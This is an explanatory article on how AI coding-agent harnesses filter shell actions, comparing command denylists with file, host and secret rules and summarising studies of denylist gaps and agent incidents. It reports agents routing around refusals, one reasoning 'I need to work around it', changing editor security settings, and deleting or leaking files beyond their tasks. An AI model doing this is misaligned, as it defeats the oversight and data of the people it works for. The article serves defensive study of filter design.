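# Guarding files, hosts and secrets instead of blocking commands in AI agent filters

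## What does an agent's action filter check, and when?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. The model produces only text, so a program called the harness carries out each tool request on the user's computer and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI work this way and are used mainly for programming. Most of them give the model a shell, the program through which people type commands to an operating system. The shell lets the agent run almost anything on the machine with the same permissions as the person who started it.

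That freedom has caused a good deal of damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of trouble with agents and files, including wiped drives, erased home directories and leaked login keys. Harnesses therefore contain action filters, which allow an action, deny it or refer it to someone for a decision before it takes effect. A filter rule can take one of two forms. A command rule matches the text of a command, usually the program's name and options. A resource rule names a protected object (a file, network host or secret) and what the agent may do to it.

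Suppose a project folder contains a settings file named `.env`, which holds an API key, a string that lets anyone who has it use an online service in the owner's name. To keep the agent from reading the key, one owner forbids six commands that read files (`cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep`) whenever `.env` appears later in the line. Chen and Lin found this list in a GitHub project (*One Goal, Many Commands*, 2026). Another owner writes one rule that forbids reading the file.

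### One command from start to finish

Say the agent is looking for the reason a program fails to start, and writes `cat .env`, which prints the file.

1. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the name of the shell tool and a line of text. Nothing on the machine has changed yet.
2. The harness checks the call. Command rules work here, and so do approval prompts, hooks (scripts of the user's own that inspect each call) and, in some products, a second model that judges the action. For a shell command, all of them have to work from its text.
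3. The shell expands the line. It splits the line at operators such as `&&`, puts values in place of variables and file names in place of wildcards, and connects inputs and outputs. What comes out may differ from the text that the harness checked.
4. The shell starts the program `cat` with the argument `.env`. Programs can start further programs, and these lie outside the harness's view. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing agent policies in the operating system, makes this objection to every check at the tool boundary: it covers only requests that pass through the harness.
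5. `cat` asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the file. Such a request is a system call, and an ordinary program cannot open a file or a network connection without one. A sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits which files and hosts a process can reach, does its checking here.
6. The contents of the file go back through the harness to the model. Another command might instead have changed a file or sent data to a remote host. An experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built can hold changes back until the user accepts them, but nothing at this stage can undo the reading of a secret.

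Checking later works better for some actions and worse for others. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares what a check before dispatch and a sandbox can inspect. When a tool reads a file, the early check can inspect the path as the agent wrote it, while the sandbox can inspect the path as the operating system resolves it. When a tool posts data to a web service, the early check can inspect the whole message, but the sandbox can inspect only the destination.

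The third step causes most of the trouble for shell commands. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the permission layer more to reading a command as the shell reads it than to the rules. The harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all predict what the shell will do before it runs a command, but they handle this differently. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and strips a fixed set of wrappers (programs such as `timeout` that run another command) before it matches any rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules* documentation, Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. It matches a script with variables, wildcards or redirections whole, as one call to the shell. OpenCode, an open-source harness, returns an error and does not run a command if its scanner cannot safely analyse it,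 according to its *Permissions* documentation.

### The three guardrails in current coding agents

Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found three recurring guardrails: path policies on built-in file tools, pattern filters on shell commands, and sandboxes.

Path policies are the simplest of these to apply. A harness has its own tools for reading, writing and searching files, so it knows which path each call names and can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. In the comparison, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot deny access to files outside the project by default, Claude Code asks the user, and Cursor allows access. But these policies apply to the built-in tools, and an agent can also reach the same files through the shell. The University of Vermont warns Claude Code users that a control on one of these routes does not automatically cover the other.

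Pattern filters are meant to cover the shell, and they take considerable work. Claude Code ships with about 150 default rules and Copilot with 122, which fill 5,600 lines of code. OpenCode has ten and Cursor has none. Users can add their own patterns.

A sandbox acts on processes, regardless of the text that started them. Of the agents compared, Codex and Cursor turn it on by default but may offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot require the user to turn it on, and OpenCode has no sandbox.

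In 77 of the 290 reports, the shell gave access that a policy on the built-in tools did not cover. In 52, a filter judged the command's text and missed what the command changed, read or sent. In 41, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work or left too much open inside its limits. These categories can overlap. Because people file reports when something has gone wrong, the counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate per command, but they do show that all three problems occur in ordinary use and across vendors.

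The first owner's six rules apply only in the shell filter, so they don't restrict the harness's own file-reading tool. They also catch commands that never touch the file, such as a search of the source code for `process.env`, a common JavaScript expression that contains the forbidden characters. The second owner's rule is about the file, but what it covers depends on where the product enforces it. In Claude Code, a rule against reading `.env` covers the built-in tools and the file commands that the harness recognises in a shell line, such as `cat` and `head`. It does not cover a script that opens the file itself. For that, Anthropic refers users to the sandbox, whose configuration includes the same path rules. In OpenCode, the rule for reading applies to the file tool, and rules for the shell match raw command text. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer Codex mechanism, still in beta,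 in which one line denying every path ending in `.env` makes those files unavailable to any command inside the sandbox.

Some harnesses have added a model-based judge to these guardrails. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes four layers in Codex: command rules, hooks, a reviewing model named Guardian, and the sandbox. Guardian reviews commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar judge. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into a decision. It is instructed to look past the surface text of an action and assess its real-world impact. However, it still works at the second step, so it has to infer that impact from a command that has not yet run.

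### Deny, allow and ask

Most filters sort actions with three lists. In Chen and Lin's general model, the harness first checks a denylist and refuses any action that matches. It then checks an allowlist and runs any match without a prompt. Everything else goes to an ask-list, where the harness asks the user or a judging model whether to proceed. Because users approve most of the prompts they see, Chen and Lin think the denylist provides most of the protection.

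Actual products depart from this model, and the differences matter when two rules match the same action. The table draws on the documentation for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on Google's *Policy engine* for Gemini CLI, and on *Permissions* by Docker, which makes container software.

| Product | Which rule decides |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow; a more specific rule gets no preference |
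| Codex, command rules | The strictest match: forbidden, then prompt, then allow |
| Codex, file rules | The most specific path; between equals, deny |
| OpenCode | The last matching rule |
| Gemini CLI | The matching rule with the highest priority |
| Docker | Deny, then allow, then ask |

Many projects keep a harmless template named `.env.example` next to the real file. OpenCode's defaults ask before reading anything that matches `*.env.*`, then allow `*.env.example`. The last match wins, so the template opens without a prompt. The same rules in Claude Code would cause a prompt every time, because it checks ask rules before allow rules regardless of the order they are written in. Under Docker's order, they would not cause a prompt. In Gemini CLI, the rule with the highest score wins. The harness divides the rule's own priority by 1,000 and adds a base of 1 for the product's defaults, 4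 for a user's rules or 5 for an administrator's. A user's rule with priority 10 therefore scores 4.010 and beats a default rule with priority 999, which scores 1.999.

Rules are only some of the checks on a tool call, which Anthropic lists in order as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a callback to the surrounding application. Although hooks run first, a hook's approval does not override a deny rule. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes a stricter order, in which the harness settles every refusal before it consults modes, hooks, automatic checkers or people, but acknowledges that its authors' own harness does not yet do this. In Claude Code, an installed extension of the type Anthropic calls a mod can also approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless an organisation's managed settings or login are in place.

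### Why the wording varies

This matters mainly because an agent doesn't always use the same command to read a file. The command varies for three reasons.

Most variation in an agent's commands is ordinary, because a task can call for a different program, an extra option or several steps in one line. OpenAI's example of a Codex rule, for a command that displays a proposed code change, fails to match if an option comes between two of the words in the pattern. Agents chain commands together even more often. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), an account of keeping part of a research code from a coding agent, reports 64 refused commands in seven weeks of normal work. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line although only one command contained a guarded term. The paper attributes this to the fact that "a rule names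 a command rather than a read". It recorded only refusals, so it cannot show how many commands reached protected material without triggering a rule.

A second source of variation is the eager agent, which tries another way when it is refused. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model simulate the user and the tools from there. The agent then had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Depending on the model, agents tried to remove the protection or write the content another way in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. This alone is weak evidence of defiance, since a read-only file can look like a fault to fix. So Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then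 made no such attempts. Kimi K3 still made them in 13 sessions, and in one of those it acknowledged the rule and reasoned, "I need to work around it."

The form of a refusal can affect whether an agent works around it. When Claude Code's judging model blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, along with an instruction not to route around the block. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that agents sometimes achieve a refused effect by other means even without an attacker, and that well-meant recovery advice beside the refusal makes this far more common. Refusals from the operating system contain less information. In the test environments of *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under tight restrictions, the agent receives only ordinary system errors that aren't marked as policy.

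The third reason is an adversary who uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a project file, so that the agent follows them. Zhong and colleagues found this in 21 of their 290 reports, compared with 130 in which the model took a wrong action without any such prompting. It is the rarest of the three reasons in those reports and the hardest for a filter to stop, because someone chooses the wording to get past the filter. The eager agent, by contrast, is trying to finish its task, even when it knowingly works around a rule. An agent with hostile goals of its own, which Anthropic lists as a separate threat, would pose the same problem as an adversary.

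Chen and Lin assume an adversary who can dictate the agent's commands and knows every rule in the filter, which is realistic because projects often store those rules alongside their code. This adversary can get past a list of the usual wordings by finding one that the list lacks. The list can still be useful against ordinary variation, and Anthropic claims little more for its shell rules, which it says cover the form that Claude usually produces and are not "a security boundary around the program".

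## Why does naming the target cover wordings that naming the command misses?

The two owners in the `.env` example want the same thing, but the first has to think of every command that can read the file, and the second only has to think of the file. The case for the second owner's rule goes like this:

1. Many commands have the same effect, and one command can have many effects.
2. Nobody can reliably work out from a command's text what it will do.
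3. A program that reads, changes or deletes a file has to ask the kernel to do it, and only a few kinds of system call exist for asking.
4. A check on those calls therefore covers every command, including those that nobody thought to list.

The conclusion holds only under certain conditions, which computer security researchers worked out in the 1970s for machines that many people shared.

### Commands and effects

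Chen and Lin define the terms precisely. A deny rule r takes a command and its arguments and returns true if it blocks them:

r : C × Aⁿ → {true, false}

Here C is the set of commands on the machine, A is the set of possible arguments, and n is the number of arguments. An operation o is a change in the state of the system:

o : S → S

S might be the set of all states the file system can be in. A command performs an operation o if it takes the system from a state s to the state o(s). Chen and Lin count printing a file's contents as a change of state, so reading is an operation, as are writing, creating, deleting, copying and changing a file's permissions or owner.

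In their terms, a denylist blocks an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it. The operation is "fully blocked" if the list blocks every such command, and "incompletely blocked" if it misses some. The first owner's list incompletely blocks reading `.env`, because the ordinary features of programs for copying and comparing files can also print a file's contents, without any security flaw.

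The function r takes a name and some strings as input, but not the state of the system. It can therefore return different results for two commands that do the same thing to a file.

Chen and Lin have to guess what each owner meant to forbid, and they assume it was any operation that the list blocks at least once. That seems right when six rules all concern reading `.env`, but it is less certain when an owner forbids one drastic way of deleting files and doesn't mind the others.

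Conversely, one command can do many things. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. They also describe a project where a compromised dependency makes the build quietly read the user's login key and change the shell configuration, although the command line is the same as for a harmless build.

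*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that monitors what an agent's commands do and checks this against a policy, gives a starker example. An agent uploads a status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the identical upload command again. The first upload is harmless, but the second leaks the inventory. A filter that looks only at the current command has to treat them alike, and so does a simple rule about the report file. Tether separates them only because it also tracks where the file's contents came from.

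Switching between a denylist and an allowlist exchanges one problem for another. A denylist fails mostly by letting through commands that nobody listed, while an allowlist fails mostly because a permitted command can do something the owner never meant to permit.

### Predicting effects from text

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, limits how well a filter can judge commands by what they would do instead of by their names. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

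*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a gatekeeper that reads an agent's code before it runs cannot always tell whether the code is safe. Any computation can be put in a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something forbidden. That program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper that could always recognise safe programs could therefore tell which computations finish, which Turing proved no procedure can do. One of the paper's examples searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes and does something forbidden only if it finds one, so certifying it as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

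Watching a program run can show that it does something forbidden, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider classified security policies by the kinds of mechanism that can enforce them. Analyzing a program before it runs can enforce only policies for which a procedure can always decide whether a program complies. A monitor that can stop a program partway through can also enforce some other policies, such as a ban on ever opening a certain file, because it can step in when the program tries to open it.

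A time limit makes the question answerable: if programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. So a check that is always much quicker than a sandbox run must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

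This may matter less in practice, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It can admit a list of simple, recognisably harmless ones and refuse the rest. Hard cases also seem to be rare unless someone looks for them. Of 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle generated, 1.6% did the forbidden thing, and watching for 128 steps caught all of those. Random instructions are a poor stand-in for an agent's commands, but Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". It should therefore worry someone who expects prompt injection more than someone who only expects an agent to overreach while doing its task.

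A much simpler, everyday obstacle is that a shell filter often has only one line to read, while Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the whole program. The line `python3 setup.py` doesn't contain the script, and its effect may also depend on environment variables, the current folder, configuration files and whatever a server sends back. A filter could also read the script, but the script may load more code or change between the check and the run. Sistla and colleagues gave up on prediction for this reason. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and decides afterwards whether to release the results.

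### From many programs to a few system calls

Programs that look unrelated make similar requests of the kernel. In the *Tether* example, the upload and copy commands have different names and options, but both have to open and read a file. The upload command then connects to the website and sends the report, while the copy command writes the inventory to another file. Tether reduces the system calls of all shell commands to eleven abstract actions, such as reading, writing, deleting, copying and uploading. Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system likewise handles changes to files through a short list of requests, including creating, truncating, deleting and renaming.

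A resource rule can work on these requests directly. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating system security, describes enforcement as authorising subjects (such as processes) to perform operations (such as reading) on objects (such as files and network sockets). In the same notation as before, a resource rule q is

q : P × O × K → {allow, deny}

where P is the set of processes, O the set of protected objects and K the kinds of access. The second owner's rule is q(p, `.env`, read) = deny, for every process p that the agent starts, directly or through another program.

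A command can print the contents of `.env` only if one of its processes asks the kernel to open that file for reading. q denies this request for every such process, so the command can't read the file. This is true however the agent words the command, and whether it uses `cat` or a new program that it wrote after the owner wrote the rule.

A rule that names a file works only if it covers the process that opens the file, which might be a background service acting on the agent's behalf. The kernel must also apply the rule whichever of the file's names is used. The rule protects only the file, not the key inside it, so a copy of the key elsewhere needs its own protection. This approach suits network hosts fairly well, because a program must go through the kernel to open a connection. It suits secrets less well, because a key in an environment variable is already in the program's memory when it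 starts, and the program can read it without another system call.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which policies a gate can enforce if it has to decide before an agent's action takes effect. A gate with fixed rules can enforce policies for which every violation happens at a definite moment that the gate can recognise from what it has recorded. The gate must also be able to determine correctly the facts about each action on which the policy depends. It can enforce "Never read `.env`" if it can tell whether the present action reads `.env`. It can tell this from a system call to open the file, but often can only guess from a shell command.

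Ray shows that when a gate can't reliably tell harmful actions from harmless ones, the information it has limits how well it can trade off blocking harmless actions against missing harmful ones. More information never makes the best possible trade-off worse. This result assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent tries next, which is doubtful for agents that look for another way. Ray also gives a case where watching system calls wouldn't be enough. An email assistant can enforce a daily limit on payments by counting, but enforcing a ban on sending personal data to strangers requires judging what counts as personal data.

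### Counting the rules

Suppose M programs on a machine can read files, and the owner wants to protect N files. A denylist that names both program and file needs M × N rules, while a list of files needs N. Installing another program that reads files adds N rules to the denylist and none to the file list. Protecting another file adds M rules to the denylist and one to the file list.

Chen and Lin measured something close to M on a standard installation of Debian Linux. To block reading completely, each denylist in their sample would have needed at least 200 more commands, and 217 on average. For ten protected files, that is 2,170 missing rules, while a list of resources needs ten rules in total. The count is a minimum because a language model proposed the candidate commands and may have missed some, and because Chen and Lin left out combinations of commands that can read a file together. Since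 an agent can write its own programs, M has no real upper limit.

The gap is smaller for some operations. Blocking deletion completely would have required blocking 54 more commands on average, while blocking changes to a file's permissions would have required only three more. An owner could plausibly list all three, at least for the programs that come with the system.

The owner could shorten the command list in two obvious ways. One is to forbid all M programs, whatever file they open, but then the agent could hardly read its own project. The other is to refuse any command line that contains `.env`, whichever program it runs. This takes only one rule per file, the same as a resource rule, and it names the file, but it is still a text rule.

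### What the rule names, where the check happens, and the default

Comparisons of command rules with resource rules easily mix up three separate choices. The first is whether the rule names a command or an object. The second is whether the check examines the command's text before it runs or the access when it happens. The third is what happens by default to anything no rule mentions. The table shows some of the combinations.

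| Rule | What it names | Where the check happens | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse `cat` followed by `.env` | Command and file name | Text | Allow or ask |
| Refuse any command line containing `.env` | File name | Text | Allow or ask |
| Run only the commands on a list | Command | Text | Deny |
| Have the operating system refuse to start `cat` | Program | Access | Allow |
| List `.env` under `denyRead` in Claude Code's sandbox | File | Access | Allow |
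| Open only the folders on a list | File | Access | Deny |

Suppose the owner keeps the text filter but has it search every command line for `.env` instead of for particular commands. The filter now catches programs that nobody listed, as long as the agent spells out the file name. It misses lines in which a wildcard, a variable or a script supplies the name, and it still stops harmless searches for `process.env`. This change should help a good deal with ordinary variation in how an agent words its commands, but much less with an adversary.

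Suppose instead that the owner changes only where the check happens, and has the operating system refuse to start `cat`. Quoting and expansion tricks no longer matter, because the shell has already processed them by then. The refusal also applies when another program tries to start `cat`. But every other program that reads files can still read `.env`, so the owner still needs a list of programs.

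The coverage in the argument about q comes from combining both changes. The filter names the file, so it doesn't need a list of programs, and it checks when the file is accessed, so it doesn't need to interpret text.

A strict default solves a different problem by protecting files that nobody listed. If the key in `.env` is also in an old backup, a `denyRead` rule for `.env` leaves the backup readable, while a sandbox that opens only certain folders may well block access to it. A strict default helps command rules too. An allowlist of commands refuses every unlisted wording without naming any files, but the agent can still do anything the listed commands allow.

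A command denylist and a sandbox that opens only the project folder differ in three ways, so part of the sandbox's advantage comes from its default. Chen and Lin's counts are about denylists and don't show how well a strict allowlist of commands would do. But such an allowlist gets its coverage by refusing a lot of legitimate work. A check on the file itself gives that file the same coverage and still lets the agent use any program on other files. That is the best reason to prefer checking the file, and it holds whatever the default is.

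### Conditions for the check

Most of the conditions on such a check come from work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, and had to assume that some of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs, including the kind of access, such as reading or writing, against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test.

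An agent with a shell is in much the same position as Anderson's hostile user, since both can write and run programs from inside the machine. Current harnesses meet the three conditions unevenly.

Tampering is a real danger where the agent can write to the files that hold the rules, since a rule on `.env` gives little protection if the agent can delete that rule. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include agents that used their free access to the project folder to change the editor's security settings.

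An agent can sometimes get around the check just by using a different tool. According to Anthropic, a `denyRead` entry in Claude Code's sandbox does not stop the built-in tool for reading files. Hooks and some helper programs that Claude Code starts also run outside the sandbox. An owner who wants to protect `.env` therefore needs a permission rule for the built-in tool as well. Zhong and colleagues' file system closes more of these gaps for shell commands, because it serves as each command's root file system and no path bypasses it.

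*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made this condition a general principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a reliable way to identify who is asking. It also calls for skepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because permissions may have changed since.

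Harnesses often remember a user's answers to permission prompts. In one Codex prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked for a change to a single file, and Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepts has approved a form of command, which may change a different file next time. Approval to edit the file would at least be limited to that file.

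Present systems meet the smallness condition least well. Anderson thought operating systems of some 100,000 instructions were practically impossible to validate, and today's kernels are far larger. Tether depends on the kernel, the software that traces system calls, the layered file system, a network proxy, the code that turns system calls into abstract actions, and the tools that check and run its policies. A text filter does no better, because it relies on the same kernel and also needs an accurate model of the shell.

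Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. A denylist of files can fail this way by omitting a forgotten backup of a key, so it has the same weakness as a denylist of commands. Tether also allows an action when no rule matches it.

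Agents make the strict default harder to live with than this comparison suggests. Some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports got so many offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox that they turned the sandbox off. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability also applies here. It requires protection that people can apply routinely, without translating what they want into an unfamiliar language. A rule against reading `.env` is much closer to what the file's owner has in mind than a list of two hundred commands.

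## How often do lists of forbidden commands fail?

Two studies from 2026 provide most of the data on how many real command lists are incomplete and how much harm results. Chen and Lin collected denylists that people had written for their agents and searched them for gaps. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, and traced the causes. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by subject and found only these two that examine whether rules already in use work.

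### How Chen and Lin tested the lists

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode can keep their command rules in a project's settings file, and many people publish that file on GitHub with their code. Chen and Lin found 24,453 projects with a denylist for Claude Code and randomly sampled 1,000. They added 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, where the feature was still experimental. The full sample has 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules, or about eight rules per list. Most of the projects are obscure. Only 11 have 1,000 or more stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, and 1,629 have fewer than 100.

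Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve to find out which commands on a standard Debian Linux system can do each of seven things to a file: read it, write to it, create it, delete it, copy it, change its permissions or change its owner.

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a command's documentation and proposes a way for the command to perform one of the seven operations without help from other commands.
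2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in a sandbox on specially prepared files and checks what happened to them. To test for reading, it puts a random string in a file and looks for that string in the output. To test for deletion, it checks whether the file is gone.
3. If the operation didn't happen, the model sees the error and tries to repair its proposal, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve puts the commands on each denylist through the same steps, to infer which operations the owner meant to block. Any other command that performs one of those operations is a gap in the list.

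The sandbox run is the strongest part of the design. Language models sometimes invent options that a command doesn't have, but an invented option won't delete a file. The gaps Chen and Lin count are therefore real, although the model may have missed others. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an adversary could do the same with few resources.

### How many lists had gaps

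Most lists that tried to block an operation, such as copying, missed at least one command that performs it. The share that failed in this way ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. These percentages exclude lists that didn't try to block the operation.

Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 such projects, so this is weak evidence that popular projects do slightly better. The share was at least 44% in every popularity group for every operation, and at least 46% for every agent. Chen and Lin also found commands missing from Claude Code's built-in denylist, which Anthropic's developers maintain.

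A list with one gap counts the same in these percentages as a list with two hundred. The number of commands an owner would have to add is a better measure of how incomplete the lists are.

| Operation | Fewest missing commands | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
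| Change owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

For reading, the most thorough of the incomplete lists needed only 22 fewer additional commands than the least thorough. Effort made little difference for reading but a lot for writing, where one list needed only five more commands. To close the gaps in all the operations it tried to block, the average list needed 180 more commands and the worst needed 603. The average is lower than the figure for reading alone, probably because many lists don't mention reading. Deletion is the operation that most lists try to block.

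The owner of the research code in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* wanted to protect two paths. Over five weeks, the list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586. The number of different command names in it rose from 10 to 145, with successive revisions adding 118, 13, 4 and 0 names.

The last revision still had to fix an omission, although the list seemed nearly complete. Until then, fifteen commands that the owner had forbidden for the protected directory were allowed on the protected file, because the script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each. The rule language couldn't express that both needed the same protection. The list may also have stopped gaining new names only because the owner had run out of ideas. The final count of 145 is well short of the 200 or more that Chen and Lin's figures suggest for reading, though the two systems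 don't have the same programs installed.

### Why owners miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations: owners don't know a command exists, they leave it off the list because they need it for harmless work, or they know the command but don't realise what it can do.

To test whether owners overlook commands they don't know, Chen and Lin ranked commands by popularity among Debian users. Less popular commands were more likely to be gaps, especially for reading, writing and creating files. For deletion, popularity made practically no difference. Chen and Lin take this as confirmation that owners overlook unfamiliar commands.

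They also consider the effect of versatility confirmed. They compared 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations with 109 that perform only one. The median versatile command got past 664 lists and the median single-purpose command got past 281, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). However, the count combines all seven operations, so a command that can both read and delete has more ways to get past a list. That alone could produce a difference, even if no owner left a command off on purpose.

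Chen and Lin reject the third explanation, hidden functions. They judged what a command appears to be for by its TLDR page, a short community-written summary of its most common uses. If hidden functions were the main problem, the gaps should be concentrated among commands whose summaries don't mention the operation. Instead, a command was a gap for an operation 40.1% of the time when its summary mentioned that operation, compared with 5.7% when it didn't. For reading, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%.

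This test is less decisive than it looks, because a command whose summary mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read them, and a command that can't read files can't be a gap for reading. The percentages also don't show where most of the gaps are, because that depends on how many commands are in each group. A better test would take only the commands that can perform an operation and check whether owners more often miss the ones whose summaries don't mention it.

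The causes call for different remedies. An owner who doesn't know the commands could copy a better list, which ShellSieve could produce with little effort. A better list doesn't help an owner who needs a versatile command for other files. That owner wants only to protect the file, but has to forbid each versatile command for that file alone.

### What the percentages leave out

Chen and Lin infer each owner's intention from the list, which probably makes some lists look worse than they are. For example, they don't treat running code as a separate operation, so if an owner forbids a command because it can run arbitrary code, they count the list as an attempt to block the file operations that the command can perform. The owner may only have wanted to stop the agent from running unreviewed scripts, not to block every way of creating or deleting a file.

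Other choices make the lists look more effective. ShellSieve misses combinations of commands, programs that the agent writes itself and anything the model doesn't propose. Chen and Lin call their figures a lower bound because of this last gap, but that is only safe to say about the number of commands that can perform an operation. The share of owners whose lists failed to do what they wanted could be higher or lower, because it depends on guesses about what they intended.

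All the measurements come from one Debian 13.5 image. A stripped-down container has fewer programs and would probably show fewer gaps, while a developer's computer may have many more. The study covers secrets only if they are stored in files, and it leaves out network operations, so it doesn't measure how well lists keep an agent away from a forbidden host or stop it from sending data out.

No agent took part in the test, so the study shows that the list can be bypassed, but not how often an agent would do so. An agent that sticks to the usual commands might work for months under a list with two hundred gaps and never use one.

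### What went wrong in 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of what agents had actually done, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the reports, 205, are GitHub issues, while 31 come from social media, 25 from the products' own forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government register of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports they kept, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it caused harm.

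They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent disagreed with them, so small differences between the counts shouldn't be given much weight. The counts add up to more than 290 because a report can have more than one cause.

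| Where the cause lies | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any of the causes below | 168 |
| | Wrong action: wrong goal (76), too wide a scope (50), incorrect use of a tool (27) | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed: ignored (38), lost from the model's context (28) | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness | Any of the causes below | 218 |
| | Failed guardrail: shell access around tool policies (77), filter blind to effects (52), ill-fitting sandbox (41) | 147 |
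| | Rigid policy | 130 |
| User | Any of the causes below | 105 |
| | Automatic approval of every action | 80 |
| | Uninformative approval prompt | 31 |

The 52 reports about filters come closest to Chen and Lin's subject, but not all of them describe failures of denylists. Some concern allowlists that let through a forbidden command because the agent had chained it to a permitted one. In at least one, the filter kept asking about a command that the user had already approved, because it failed to recognise the command.

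In some of the 77 reports about shell access, the harness had a rule denying access to a particular file but enforced it only in its own file tools. The reports therefore support rules about files only if those rules also cover access through the shell.

Rigid policies, the subject of 130 reports, are a problem whether rules block commands or guard files. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allow agents to write anywhere in the project, and such loose policies have let agents overwrite credential files and throw away uncommitted work. Strict policies can do damage indirectly, when users get annoyed and turn them off. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Guarding files instead of blocking commands wouldn't have solved this, because the user needed the agent to delete some files and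 not others.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded the effects in the 207 reports that describe harm or demonstrate an attack. Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42%. A sandbox that kept the agent inside that folder might have prevented much of this outside harm, but would have done little about damage to the project itself. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved a permanent loss.

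Many of these failures began when an agent misunderstood its task. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. Neither a command rule nor a file rule would prevent this if the agent had permission to delete those files.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Dividing 52 by 290 gives 18%, but that is a share of the reports, not of the commands that agents ran. Suppose agents run N commands, a filter misjudges a fraction f of them, and a fraction d of those mistakes end up in public reports that researchers find. The number of reports R is then

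R = N × f × d

For filters, R is 52, but nobody knows N or d, so f could be almost anything. If one mistake in a hundred is reported this way, the 52 reports represent 5,200 mistakes. If one in ten thousand is, they represent 520,000. The range of 69.0% to 98.6% comes from Chen and Lin alone, though Rashidi at one point attributes it to both studies, and it is a share of lists rather than of commands.

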